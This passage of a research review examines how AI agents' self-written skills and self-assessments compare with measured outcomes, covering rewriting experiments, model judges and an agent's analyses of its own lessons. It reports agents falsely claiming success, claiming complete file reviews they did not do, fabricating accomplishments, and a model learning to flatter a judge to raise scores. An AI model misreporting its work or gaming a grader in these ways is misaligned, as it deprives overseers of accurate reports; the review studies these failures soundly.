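Averaged over the models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten drafts, which the models could have supplied themselves, were still intact after thirty rewrites. The figure was 23.1% for items found in none of the drafts, which only the expert had supplied. On SkillsBench, when one of these expert-only items disappeared in the first rewrite, it was back at round thirty only 6% of the time.

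Ten drafts might miss an item that a model writes occasionally. To check, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more drafts of each skill on SkillsBench. On average, an item missing from the first ten drafts appeared in 1.1% of the new ones, while an item present in all ten appeared in 95.1%.

A language model also judged whether each rewrite had kept an item, which is another possible source of error. When the experimenters gave it the original skill in place of the rewrite, it correctly reported no losses. When they gave it a skill for a different task, it wrongly marked only 1.3% of the items as kept. Two other models repeated the judgements on 20 tasks, and both found a large gap, although one put it at 40.7 points, compared with the original judge's 49.5.

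The judge recorded whether an item had survived but didn't assess whether removing it was a mistake. An expert's skill can contain wrong or outdated advice that a good editor would cut. It took a separate experiment to show that the missing items mattered.

### Putting the lost items back

Guo and colleagues took the skills from round thirty and removed any passages containing a weakened or altered version of a lost item. They then restored the expert's original wording in three ways and reran the agents on SkillsBench.

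| Version of the skill | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| Restoring lost items found in at least one draft | 30.1% |
| Restoring lost items found in no draft | 34.5% |
| Restoring all lost items | 35.8% |
| Expert's original | 40.2% |

Restoring the lost items that no draft contained recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. This is good evidence that losing the items no draft contained caused much of the decline. However, some of the advantage could come from putting back more text, because more of these items had been lost. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the published percentages imply about 2,500 lost items that no draft contained and about 1,600 others.

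A second experiment controlled for this by deleting text from the expert's original skills. In one version, Guo and colleagues removed only items that no draft contained, and in another they removed the same number of words from the other items. Each deletion took out a little under a quarter of the text. Removing the items missing from the drafts lowered the pass rate by an average of 4.6 points, while removing text from the other items raised it by 0.6. Both models tested showed this difference, but its size is uncertain because there were only two models and one run per task.

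The losses were larger still when the text contained rules that a model could not work out from general knowledge, such as a particular airline's refund rules. On τ²-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop according to a written policy. After thirty rewrites of the two policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the rules that no draft contained raised the rates to 48.2% and 37.8%. Restoring the other lost rules did not help GPT-5.6-Luna and barely helped GPT-6.1-Sol.

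### SkillDiff: marking the text instead of changing it

If rewriting tends to remove the most useful parts of a skill, it may be better to leave the text alone and draw attention to those parts. SkillDiff, a method from Guo and colleagues, does this. The model again writes ten drafts from the topic, and a judge finds the items in the expert's skill that none of the drafts contains. The method tags each item "FOCUS" and adds a short note at the top with an instruction for the agent to carry the items' details into its plan instead of replacing them with a generic approach. Skills on SkillsBench receive an average of 31 tags. The change is also easy to undo, since deleting the tags and the note restores the original exactly.

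SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points on average, and all six models improved. The gains ranged from 1.1 points, which is one task, to 12.6 for GPT-5.6-Luna. The other five models gained 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna's score varied by about four points between runs of the benchmark, so some of its gain may be luck. The experiment also didn't test tags on randomly chosen items, so part of the improvement might come from a general reminder to follow the skill closely.

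An assistant could run SkillDiff without an answer key, since it needs only the text and the model's own drafts, but the evidence that it works came from tasks with an answer key. Guo and colleagues also suggest using the same drafts to identify which items the model should leave untouched when rewriting a skill, but they did not test this.

### Skills that agents write before trying the task

An assistant often writes a skill without any expert text to start from. Li and colleagues tested this on the 87-task edition of SkillsBench. In one session, an agent read the task and looked through the working files, with instructions to write a reusable skill and not to solve the task directly. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only that skill available. The researchers tried three combinations of agent software and model.

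| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Expert's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skill. The expert's skills helped all three, so the agents could benefit from good instructions.

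Bad advice explains only some of this loss. Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs with especially large differences between conditions. In ten of the twelve from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill it had been given. The skill's advice could not have misled the agent in those runs, so the drop of about 11 points for these two agents remains partly unexplained. With Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared a single trial, and on one task the writing session used up the time before the solving session had produced anything.

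Some skills caused harm when the agent used them. On a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the expert's skill called for several checks, but the agent's version replaced them with a single script whose limits were too loose to flag its own implausible output. In another case, a self-written skill stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the answer key had been stricter than the task justified.

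One of the best results for a self-written skill is no more encouraging, because the skill was specific to one task. On a web page repair task, the agent succeeded every time with its own skill and failed every time with the expert's. Its skill named that page's faulty components and listed the elements the test would check, so it would be of little use on another page.

### Skills written after a success

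Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *MUSE-Autoskill*. Their agent first attempts each task without a skill. If it produces a usable run, it turns that run into a skill, then uses the skill in five new attempts at the same task. The agent created skills for 47 of 75 SkillsBench tasks. On those 47, its average score was 74.92% without a skill, 81.17% with an expert's skill and 85.24% with its own.

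The agent learned only from the 47 tasks on which the benchmark had given it at least some credit. Without skills, it scored 46.95% on the full set of 75, or about 35.2 complete successes. A score of 74.92% on the 47 tasks is also about 35.2 successes, so the agent had scored practically nothing on the other 28. A deployed assistant would have to identify its successes without a benchmark's scores.

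By the same arithmetic, expert skills raised the agent's score on the remaining 28 tasks from zero to about 24%. The agent had no usable runs on these tasks and wrote no skills for them. It could make an occasional success more reliable, but it could not supply knowledge it lacked. Its own skills raised the overall score from 46.95% to 53.42%, counting the 28 tasks as failures, while expert skills raised it to 59.67%.

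Testing the skills before storing them probably contributed little. MUSE-Autoskill can write unit tests for a skill and block the skill until it passes them, but only 8% of its stored skills included unit tests. The others had to pass weaker checks, such as whether they ran without errors. It seems more important that each skill recorded a procedure that had already worked.

Codex used GPT-5.5 in both studies, which makes its two results easier to compare. Its score fell by 11.3 points when it wrote skills before attempting the tasks, but rose by 2.7 points on the full set of 75 tasks when it wrote them from usable runs. The studies also differed in which tasks they used and how they supplied the skills, so when the skills were written may not explain the whole difference.

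Reusing the same task also favours the skill. The simulated household agent that learned to go to desk 1 gained in the same way, because its lesson was about a room it was about to enter again. MUSE-Autoskill acknowledges that its design may overstate the gains. An inspection found no copied answers in the skills, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run.

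One skill for controlling a heating system even lowered the success rate on its own task, from 80% to 20%. It preserved a calibration method that had worked once but was sensitive to random variation. An assistant that had seen only the original success would have had no reason to doubt the skill.

### Generated skills that beat handwritten ones

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTER, a benchmark with 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills. Each skill has a handwritten version, adapted from public sources, and one written by a language model. The experimenters placed one version in the prompt and gave the model a single attempt, without tools or retries. They published detailed results for 13 models in the four job roles where skills mattered most. Across these 52 pairings of model and role, the model-written version scored higher than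 the handwritten one 37 times and higher than no skill 40 times.

This result does not contradict the rewriting experiment. A generated skill can beat an adapted public document without matching a specialist's knowledge, and no model had repeatedly rewritten the handwritten version. The generated skills were also reference texts that served many tasks, and they were already in the model's prompt, so it could not overlook them. It is unclear whether anyone had revised them based on results before the comparison, so AFTER cannot show whether untested skills help.

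Belikova and colleagues report a small average gain of 2.8 points over having no skill, but this figure uses whichever version of the skill scored higher for each model. An assistant would have to choose a version before knowing the scores, so it could expect a somewhat smaller gain.

AFTER also includes an experiment with feedback, in which the agent Codex read records of attempts with the handwritten skills, identified recurring failures and revised the skills once. The procedure adopts a revision only if it scores better on separate validation tasks. This round raised the share of fully solved tasks by 3.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. In the rewriting study, a single round without feedback had lowered the SkillsBench pass rate by 7.1 points. The benchmarks and starting skills differ, but the contrast suggests that the model's ability to write is not the main obstacle.

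### Where the results entered

The experiments disagree less once it is clear what information each model had before it made the change.

| Experiment | Information behind the change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | An expert's skill and its topic | Expert's original skill | −14.6 points after 30 rounds |
| Li and colleagues | The task and its files, before any attempt | No skill | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
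| Lin and colleagues, MUSE-Autoskill | One successful run on the same task | No skill | +6.5 points over all 75 tasks |
| Belikova and colleagues, one revision | Records of failures, then scored validation tasks | Skill before revision | +3.7 to +6.7 points |

The clearest way to measure the value of feedback is to take one method and remove only the labels. Shinn and colleagues did something similar with programming problems and found that an agent reflecting without tests did slightly worse than a model that did not reflect. The rewriting study cites a similar finding by Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback.

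*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), as Guo and colleagues describe it, found that rewriting loses detail even when feedback guides it. It proposes updating the text in small steps instead of replacing it. A test can protect only the details its tasks depend on, so a model may still delete a rule that matters once a year.

Feedback from a narrow set of tasks can also make a skill too specialised. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that revise skills from records of earlier work, and scored each on the tasks it had practised and on new ones. When one system, EvoSkill, learned from a narrow pool of records, its score rose by 14.9 points on the practised tasks and fell by 2.7 on the new ones. Another system, Hermes, learned from a more diverse pool and gained 3.7 points on the practised tasks and 18.0 on the new ones.

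The same thing happened between jobs. A skill for handling PDF files improved when the system adapted it to the work of project managers or data scientists, but using either group's version on the other group's tasks lowered the score by 4.8 to 7.5 points. An assistant that serves a whole office could therefore improve a skill for the colleague whose tasks it has just seen and make it worse for colleagues who do different work.

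### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

All of these experiments use tasks that a program can grade, which may not resemble work that has no check. AFTER excludes open-ended creative and conversational tasks, and its tests do not measure whether code is readable or whether a user likes the result. If rewriting a skill for supplier emails made the emails clearer and more polite, these tests would probably not detect the improvement.

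Automatic tests also depend heavily on exact details. Li and colleagues found that skills help most when they supply concrete steps and the constraints that a test checks, such as a required file format. A model is unlikely to guess details like these, and rewriting tends to remove them. Leaving them out might do little damage in work where a reader can tolerate a slightly different format.

The loss of 14.6 points may overstate the harm to hurried notes that an assistant wrote to itself, because Li and colleagues chose skills and tasks where there was more benefit to lose. They selected expert skills with an average quality rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills in general, and rejected tasks on which having a skill made no measurable difference.

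On the other hand, an assistant's notes often record facts about one user, such as which supplier insists on paper invoices or which month's file has no rows. No model would write these facts from the topic alone. The same was true of the airline and shop policies, where thirty rewrites lowered the two models' scores by 38 and 54 points. The benchmark's tests exposed the missing rules, but an office has no such tests, so a lost note might go unnoticed until a supplier asks for a missing invoice.

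## The assistant's own verdict compared with the outcome

An office without tests can still have the assistant forecast whether a change will help, report whether a task succeeded, ask a model to grade the work, or write and run its own tests. These verdicts are easy to collect every day, so an office might base its rule for accepting changes on them. Researchers have compared them with better evidence, such as hidden tests, database records and human labels.

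### Forecasts that a change will help

An assistant that stores a new rule presumably expects the rule to help. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) turned that expectation into a forecast they could score. Their system repeatedly rewrites an agent's program. Before each new version runs, a language model reads the proposed code change, the old version's results and the records of earlier changes. It estimates how likely each possible result is on each task. On a coding task, the agent might solve the problem, submit a solution that fails the tests, stop before finishing, or finish without submitting anything. The system runs the new version whatever the forecast, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual results.

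Forecasts for coding tasks are scored by Brier loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible result and what happened (1 if that result occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives all four results the same probability scores 0.75. In one example, the original forecaster scored 0.617 on a batch of changes, and a version with revised instructions scored 0.595. Always giving 50% to success and 50% to failed tests would score 0.50 on every task that ended in one of those two ways, so these forecasts seem to have contained little information about individual tasks.

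The forecasts improved with feedback. Every five changes, the system rewrote the forecaster using its past errors, and the rewritten version had the lower loss in 19 of 28 comparisons on later changes. The system also corrected its predicted scores when they had been too high or too low on average. Both methods need real results from earlier changes, which an assistant in ordinary use usually lacks.

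When the corrected forecast is lower than the old version's score, the system asks for one revision before testing the change. On 166 new coding tasks, agents developed this way gained a median of 13.25 percentage points over the starting agent, compared with 5.42 points for agents developed without forecasts or extra revisions. Some of the advantage probably comes from the extra revisions alone. Compared with a system that revised every change without a forecast, the advantage was 4.4 points on a measure of progress over the whole run, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. Xie and colleagues do not report how often changes that were forecast to help actually helped, and someone would need to know this before accepting changes on a forecast alone.

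Forecasts that nobody checks can be far too hopeful. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attempt AI research problems, describes an agent that was trying to improve a training method. After one edit it predicted that its results "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. Later it said its system was in a strong state when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. It made each prediction after a code change or job launch, without running a test. This is a single run, though the researchers saw milder versions of the same behaviour in many others.

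### Reports that a task succeeded

MUSE-Autoskill turns successful runs into skills. If an assistant did the same but relied on its own reports to decide which runs had succeeded, a failed run that it reported as a success could become a skill that teaches the wrong procedure.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of a database. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents ended between 45% and 48% of failed conversations by claiming success. For example, an agent might announce a refund that the database did not contain. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, where agents record their own verdict in a database, older models such as GPT-4o recorded a success for 75.8% of the failures on which they gave a verdict.

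The share of an agent's success claims that are false depends on how often the agent fails. In Advani's customer-service runs, agents succeeded 8,146 times and falsely claimed success 616 times. If they announced every success, only about 7% of their claims were false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports much worse results on web tasks that the experimenters had made harder. Four of the six agents that read web pages as text declared almost every run complete, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, an agent submitted a shop return, received a forged confirmation, and stopped without checking the order status.

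One recent model did much better. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested language models that write programs to control a robot. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts, while two systems built on Opus models did so on 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts. Astra also failed less often, so about 5% of its claims of success were false, compared with about 27% for each of the other two. An assistant given harder work will therefore make more false claims because it fails more often, even if it is no more inclined to overstate its success.

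Agents also overstate how much work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. They used the record of each run to check which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the missed files. The combined share of these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

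The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but they had warned their users. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to test thoroughness, so the rates may be lower for ordinary work.

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

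They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though much of the underlying work was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the healthy version was the previous one. Users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with such a problem.

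The 37% figure means that a log of "done" messages is a poor record of outcomes. It is not a failure rate, though, because a report can contain a false detail about work that succeeded.

### Grades from a model judge

One response is to have a model judge check the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using a new agent running on the same model to review the finished code. The reviewer could read the whole project but could not run the tests. For each of 100 programming tasks, it estimated the probability that the code was correct.

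| Model | Reviewer's average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The overestimates are large, but the last column matters more for judging a change. It shows the chance that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% if the reviewer were guessing. A reviewer that always overestimated by 40 points could still measure a change correctly, because the error would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. But if it rates successes and failures almost the same, its average rating will barely rise when the assistant really improves.

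Seeing the finished code did not seem to help. Agents that saw only the task and the existing project, before any attempt, did slightly better at telling future successes from failures (62%, 53% and 64%), though these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted it could find the name of a particular browser setting. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer gave it 82%, but it failed.

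Advani tested five other judges, all now fairly old, on the customer-service conversations. The best had a 64% chance of rating a true success above a false one, and a full statement of the task's requirements did not raise that figure. Confident language explains much of the judges' inaccuracy. Three of them, scoring completeness from 0 to 1, rated conversations that ended in a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome.

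A system that improves itself against such a judge may learn to exploit it. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates an agent's surroundings learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions did not become more accurate. They also describe an assistant, SALMON, that began praising its own answers, so its developers added a rule against this. However, crude flattery does not work on every judge. In another test they cite, a fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

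A judge may also favour work by its own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer to medical questions, and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to solve this, since the preference was only about 8% weaker when the judges could see the names.

Some apparent self-preference arises because a judge that cannot solve a problem may approve its own model's wrong answer without seeing the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the judges with models of similar ability. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, the correction removed 98.76% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, seven of the eleven models tested still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

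Using a related model as the judge may not remove the preference either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from the same family, and even unrelated models that behave like them. Not every model favours its own work, though. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's code, GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, but Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own.

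A judge's preference for work like its own would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if it affected both versions equally. It biases the comparison when the change makes the work more like what the judge would have written. Thirty rewrites without feedback moved experts' skills in that direction, so a judge running on the same model might have approved of the rewrites, though the experiment did not test this.

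### How a judge's errors distort a gain

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and 70% of failures, so that it wrongly passes 30% of failures. If the true success rate is p, the share of sessions that the judge passes is

0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6 × p.

When a change raises the true success rate from 50% to 60%, the judge's score rises from 60% to 66%, so a real gain of 10 points shows as 6. By the usual formula, detecting the smaller difference takes about 1,010 sessions on each side of the comparison, compared with about 385 using the true outcomes.

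Suppose the change only makes the assistant's reports sound more confident, and the judge then recognises 60% of failures instead of 70%. The true success rate stays at 50%, but the judge's score rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%.

| Effect of the change | True success rate | Failures recognised afterwards | Judge's score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | 50% → 60% | 70% | 60% → 66% | +6 points |
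| More confident reports only | 50% → 50% | 60% | 60% → 65% | +5 points |
| Worse work and more confident reports | 50% → 45% | 60% | 60% → 62.5% | +2.5 points |

The scores alone barely distinguish a real improvement of 10 points from no improvement. Collecting more sessions does not help, because the problem is not random error.

If the judge's error rates were known and stable, subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6 would give the true success rate. But the change in tone altered those error rates, so the correction gives (0.65 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 58%. This increases the false gain from 5 points to about 8.

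The assistant's own reports distort a gain in the same way. If the assistant reports success on every task it gets right and on 45% of the tasks it fails, a real gain of 10 points raises its reported success rate by only 5.5 points. An instruction to sound more certain could raise the reported rate without any real gain.

### Tests that the assistant writes

Confident language cannot change the result of a test that runs as a program, but such a test covers only what its author thought to check. Shinn and colleagues found that some wrong solutions pass as a result. A model that misunderstands a task may also put the same mistake into both the work and the test. For example, if an assistant wrongly assumes that the nightly import should continue when the file is empty, its test will probably require the import to continue.

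Testing conversations requires simulated customers as well as a judge. *DuetBench-2* (Lin, 2026) describes how Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, evaluates its own product, Duet Autopilot. Lin works at Decagon, so this is a vendor's account. Duet Autopilot edits the written procedures that an agent follows and writes simulated conversations to test the edits. A model judge decides whether the agent handled each conversation correctly.

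Decagon found that 96% of the simulations met its quality standard, meaning that they reproduced the intended situation and checked for the right result. It also compared the judge with human labels and production outcomes, and reports that the judge was 99.5% accurate. Lin gives no sample sizes and no separate accuracy for successes and failures. If 97% of the labelled cases were successes, a judge that passed everything would be 97% accurate. Decagon was also improving both the simulations and the judge during August, and it is unclear whether the final figures come from fresh cases.

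The evidence from production is mixed. At one large company, the share of customer problems that the agent resolved rose from 30% to 55% over a series of changes, but Lin describes no comparison group that would rule out other causes. More than 85% of Autopilot's changes were still live in some form after 30 days, but staff may leave a useless change in place because they don't notice that it does nothing.

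A smaller repair is more convincing because the outcome was easy to count and the link to the change was clear. In about 55 conversations a week, Autopilot's own testing tool got stuck and sent between 10 and 40 nearly identical status messages. Autopilot tightened the instructions that caused the loop, and the problem almost disappeared.

Even tests written by people can miss much of what makes work usable. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 solutions by hand, including four that had passed. None of the 15 was good enough to accept without further work. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated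 that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four.

The gap may be smaller for current assistants on ordinary work, because the model is now old and both projects have strict standards. But newer models still misreport their results. As Smyth and colleagues note, METR reported in 2026 that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks and sometimes fabricated accomplishments.

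### Separating the proposer from the grader

One partial remedy is to keep the model that proposes a change from grading it. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 SkillsBench tasks in *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*. One agent starts from an expert's skill and writes a new version. A second agent, which has seen none of the first agent's work, uses that version in a fresh copy of the task. A separate verifier then writes tests from the task description, the skill and the second agent's output, without access to the benchmark's own tests. The system uses the results to rank the skills and choose which to develop further. Without this ranking, the average score fell from 74.9% to 66.0%, so the verifier's tests contained useful information.

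However, the system also used the benchmark's hidden grader to decide when a skill was finished, which is not possible in ordinary use. The score of 74.9% also benefits from hindsight, because for each task it counts whichever skill did better in the final trials, the new one or the expert's. Using the new skills on every task raised the share of fully successful trials from 57% to 66%, and choosing the better skill for each task afterwards raised it to 73%.

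Another approach is to give the grader a different goal. Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewers to look for bugs before estimating whether the code was correct. The share of failed solutions that reviewers considered at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. For one solution that failed, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a new field would never appear in the output and gave it 25%.

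The bug-hunting instruction did not always make the reviewer better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With GPT, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions (11 and 12 points). Such an even drop would not affect a comparison of an assistant before and after a change. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for incorrect solutions, but the difference could be due to chance.

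A grader can also check each claim against the record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do this. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Such checks would catch many false reports, but the record usually ends with the session, so it can show that the agent ran a test but not that the bug stayed fixed.

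Simpler detectors can work if they learn from labelled examples. Advani trained a small program to recognise false claims of success from the words in a conversation. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best model judge caught 13%. Half of its alarms were false. It also did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on shop ones, or the reverse. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting restored most of its accuracy, so an office would still need people to check some of the work.

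### Correcting a judge with a small human audit

People can also measure a judge's errors and subtract them. In a method called prediction-powered inference, a model judge grades every session and people grade a small random sample. The difference between the two sets of grades on that sample then corrects the judge's overall result:

corrected gain = judge's gain over all sessions − judge's overstatement in the audited sessions.

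Suppose an assistant handles 2,000 sessions, half with a change and half without. The judge passes 68% of the sessions with the change and 60% of the others, an apparent gain of 8 points. People then audit 100 sessions from each side. Among the audited sessions, the judge passes 12 more than the people do with the change and 7 more without it. The apparent gain is therefore overstated by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 3 points.

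An audit of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the judge and the people disagree on 22 of the audited sessions with the change and 17 of those without it, the 95% interval for the corrected gain runs from about −10 to +16 points. The correction removes the bias, but the interval is too wide to show whether the change helped. Using the 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 14 points instead of 13, so a judge this inaccurate improves the precision very little. A judge that disagreed with people on only 5% of sessions would reduce the margin to about 7.5 points.

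More auditing would narrow the interval, but even if people graded all 2,000 sessions without error, the margin would still be about 4.4 points, which is larger than the estimated gain. Auditing 200 sessions at ten minutes each also takes about 33 hours.

Auditors have to repeat the audit for every change, because each change can alter the judge's errors, as the more confident reports did. The sample must also be random, because auditing only the sessions that led to complaints would measure the judge's errors on unusually bad work. It also helps if the auditors do not know which version of the assistant produced the work.

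The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the human grades, and someone who audits the nightly import the same day may not yet know about the missing data.

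## Records of ordinary use: comparing sessions with and without a change

The records of an assistant's daily work sometimes include a score for each session. Anyone with these scores can easily compare the average for sessions that had a certain instruction with the average for sessions that lacked it, without writing an answer key or running a task twice. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. An AI agent called Bob has published a series of analyses of its own sessions that show how much these differences can affect the comparison.

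Bob is an AI agent that runs on gptme, an open-source agent framework. A new session starts every 30 minutes, and Bob picks some work, does it and saves the result before the session ends (*How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct*, 2026). By March 2026 Bob had more than 130 lessons, which are short instruction files, mostly written after something had gone wrong. The analyses are Bob's blog posts about its own work and have had no outside review.

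Each session has a score between 0 and 1. In *Which Agent Lessons Actually Work?* (2026), Bob says a model judge graded the sessions on whether they produced something worthwhile. Other posts describe a score based on output such as commits (saved code changes), or a rating by the operator. The scores may therefore contain a judge's usual errors and may not mean the same thing in every post.

### How a lesson gets into a session

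Every lesson file lists keywords. The software looks for them in the conversation and loads the lessons that match, up to 20 per session by default. According to gptme's *Lessons* documentation, the software searches the agent's own messages as well as the user's, so a lesson can load halfway through a session because of something the agent has just written. For example, *The Lesson System* shows a lesson on file paths that loads when the phrase "file created in wrong directory" appears, by which time the agent has probably made the mistake.

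Bob calls its method leave-one-out analysis. The name suggests removing a lesson and running the work again, but Bob only sorts past sessions into two groups. For each lesson,

difference = average score of sessions with the lesson − average score of sessions without it.

A session typically loads between 5 and 15 lessons, so the difference between sessions with and without one lesson also reflects the other lessons that tend to load with it. Some lessons load too rarely to compare at all. In *Why 87% of Agent Lessons Never Fire* (2026), Bob reports that 87% of its 144 lessons never loaded in 35 sessions.

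### From a favourable reading to a doubtful one

The first analysis, *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, covered 513 sessions. A lesson about following up on open issues had a difference of +0.20. Several lessons seemed harmful, including one about double-checking actions on outside services (−0.10) and one about merge conflicts (clashing edits to the same code, −0.08). Bob noticed that these lessons often load in monitoring sessions, which produce few commits whatever the agent does, so it compared sessions only with others of the same type. The negative differences shrank by 30% to 60% while the positive ones mostly remained, and Bob concluded that most of its lessons help.

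Across 577 sessions, 16 lessons had significantly negative differences. In *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, Bob attributed almost all of them to session type, but did find one real fault in a lesson about git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The lesson was loading in 69% of sessions because its keywords matched a list of open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) in the background text. Bob could establish this by counting, without estimating the lesson's effect, and could fix it by choosing narrower keywords.

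In *Leave-One-Out Analysis* (15 March 2026), Bob named progress-despite-blockers as its most helpful lesson. The lesson suggests ways to find useful work when the main tasks are stuck. Over 616 sessions, the average score was 0.352 with the lesson and 0.098 without it. Bob called this a 3.6-fold improvement but acknowledged that the comparison could not prove that the lesson caused it.

Two days later, Bob explained in *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (2026) that a negative difference could reflect trouble that began before the lesson was loaded. A lesson about preparing files for a commit had a difference of −0.153, but one of its keywords is the error message "nothing added to commit", so the software loads it when a session is already in trouble. *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?* (2026), an analysis of 812 sessions on 18 March, still concluded that the lesson system was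 working.

Bob's significance tests do not protect against these problems, because they check only whether chance could explain a difference. With 67 lessons tested at the 5% level, about three would also appear significant by chance even if none had any effect.

*Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* (31 March 2026) covered 1,353 sessions and withdrew the earlier favourable reading of the progress-despite-blockers lesson. The raw average was still higher with the lesson (0.453) than without it (0.342), but when sessions were compared within categories of work, the difference was −0.021. Bob now thought that the lesson tended to load in sessions that were already productive, and said that the analysis could not show whether the lesson helped.

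Bob described three kinds of confounding, meaning that something else affects both whether a lesson loads and how well the session goes:

- Error signals. Keywords such as "merge conflict" and "build broken" appear when a session is already going badly.
- Choice of workflow. Keywords such as "responding to review" appear when the agent is reacting to outside events, and those sessions have different typical scores from ones that the agent starts itself.
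- Work on the system itself. Keywords such as "lesson update" appear in maintenance sessions, which the scoring treats differently from work on new features.

Time may be another cause. The published figures imply that the average score over all sessions rose from about 0.15 in the analysis of 616 sessions to 0.37 in the analysis of 1,353. Bob may have become better at its work, or the scoring may have become more generous. In either case, a lesson that loads more often in later sessions will look helpful even if it does nothing.

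Bob concluded that only withholding lessons at random would give a sound answer. It later tested its lessons by switching them off, as in *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?*.

### A helpful lesson that looks harmful

Suppose an assistant has 100 hard sessions and 100 easy ones. Without a lesson, it would succeed in 40% of the hard sessions and 70% of the easy ones. The lesson raises both rates by 5 percentage points, but its keywords describe problems, so it loads in 80 of the hard sessions and only 10 of the easy ones.

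| Sessions | With the lesson | Success rate | Without the lesson | Success rate |
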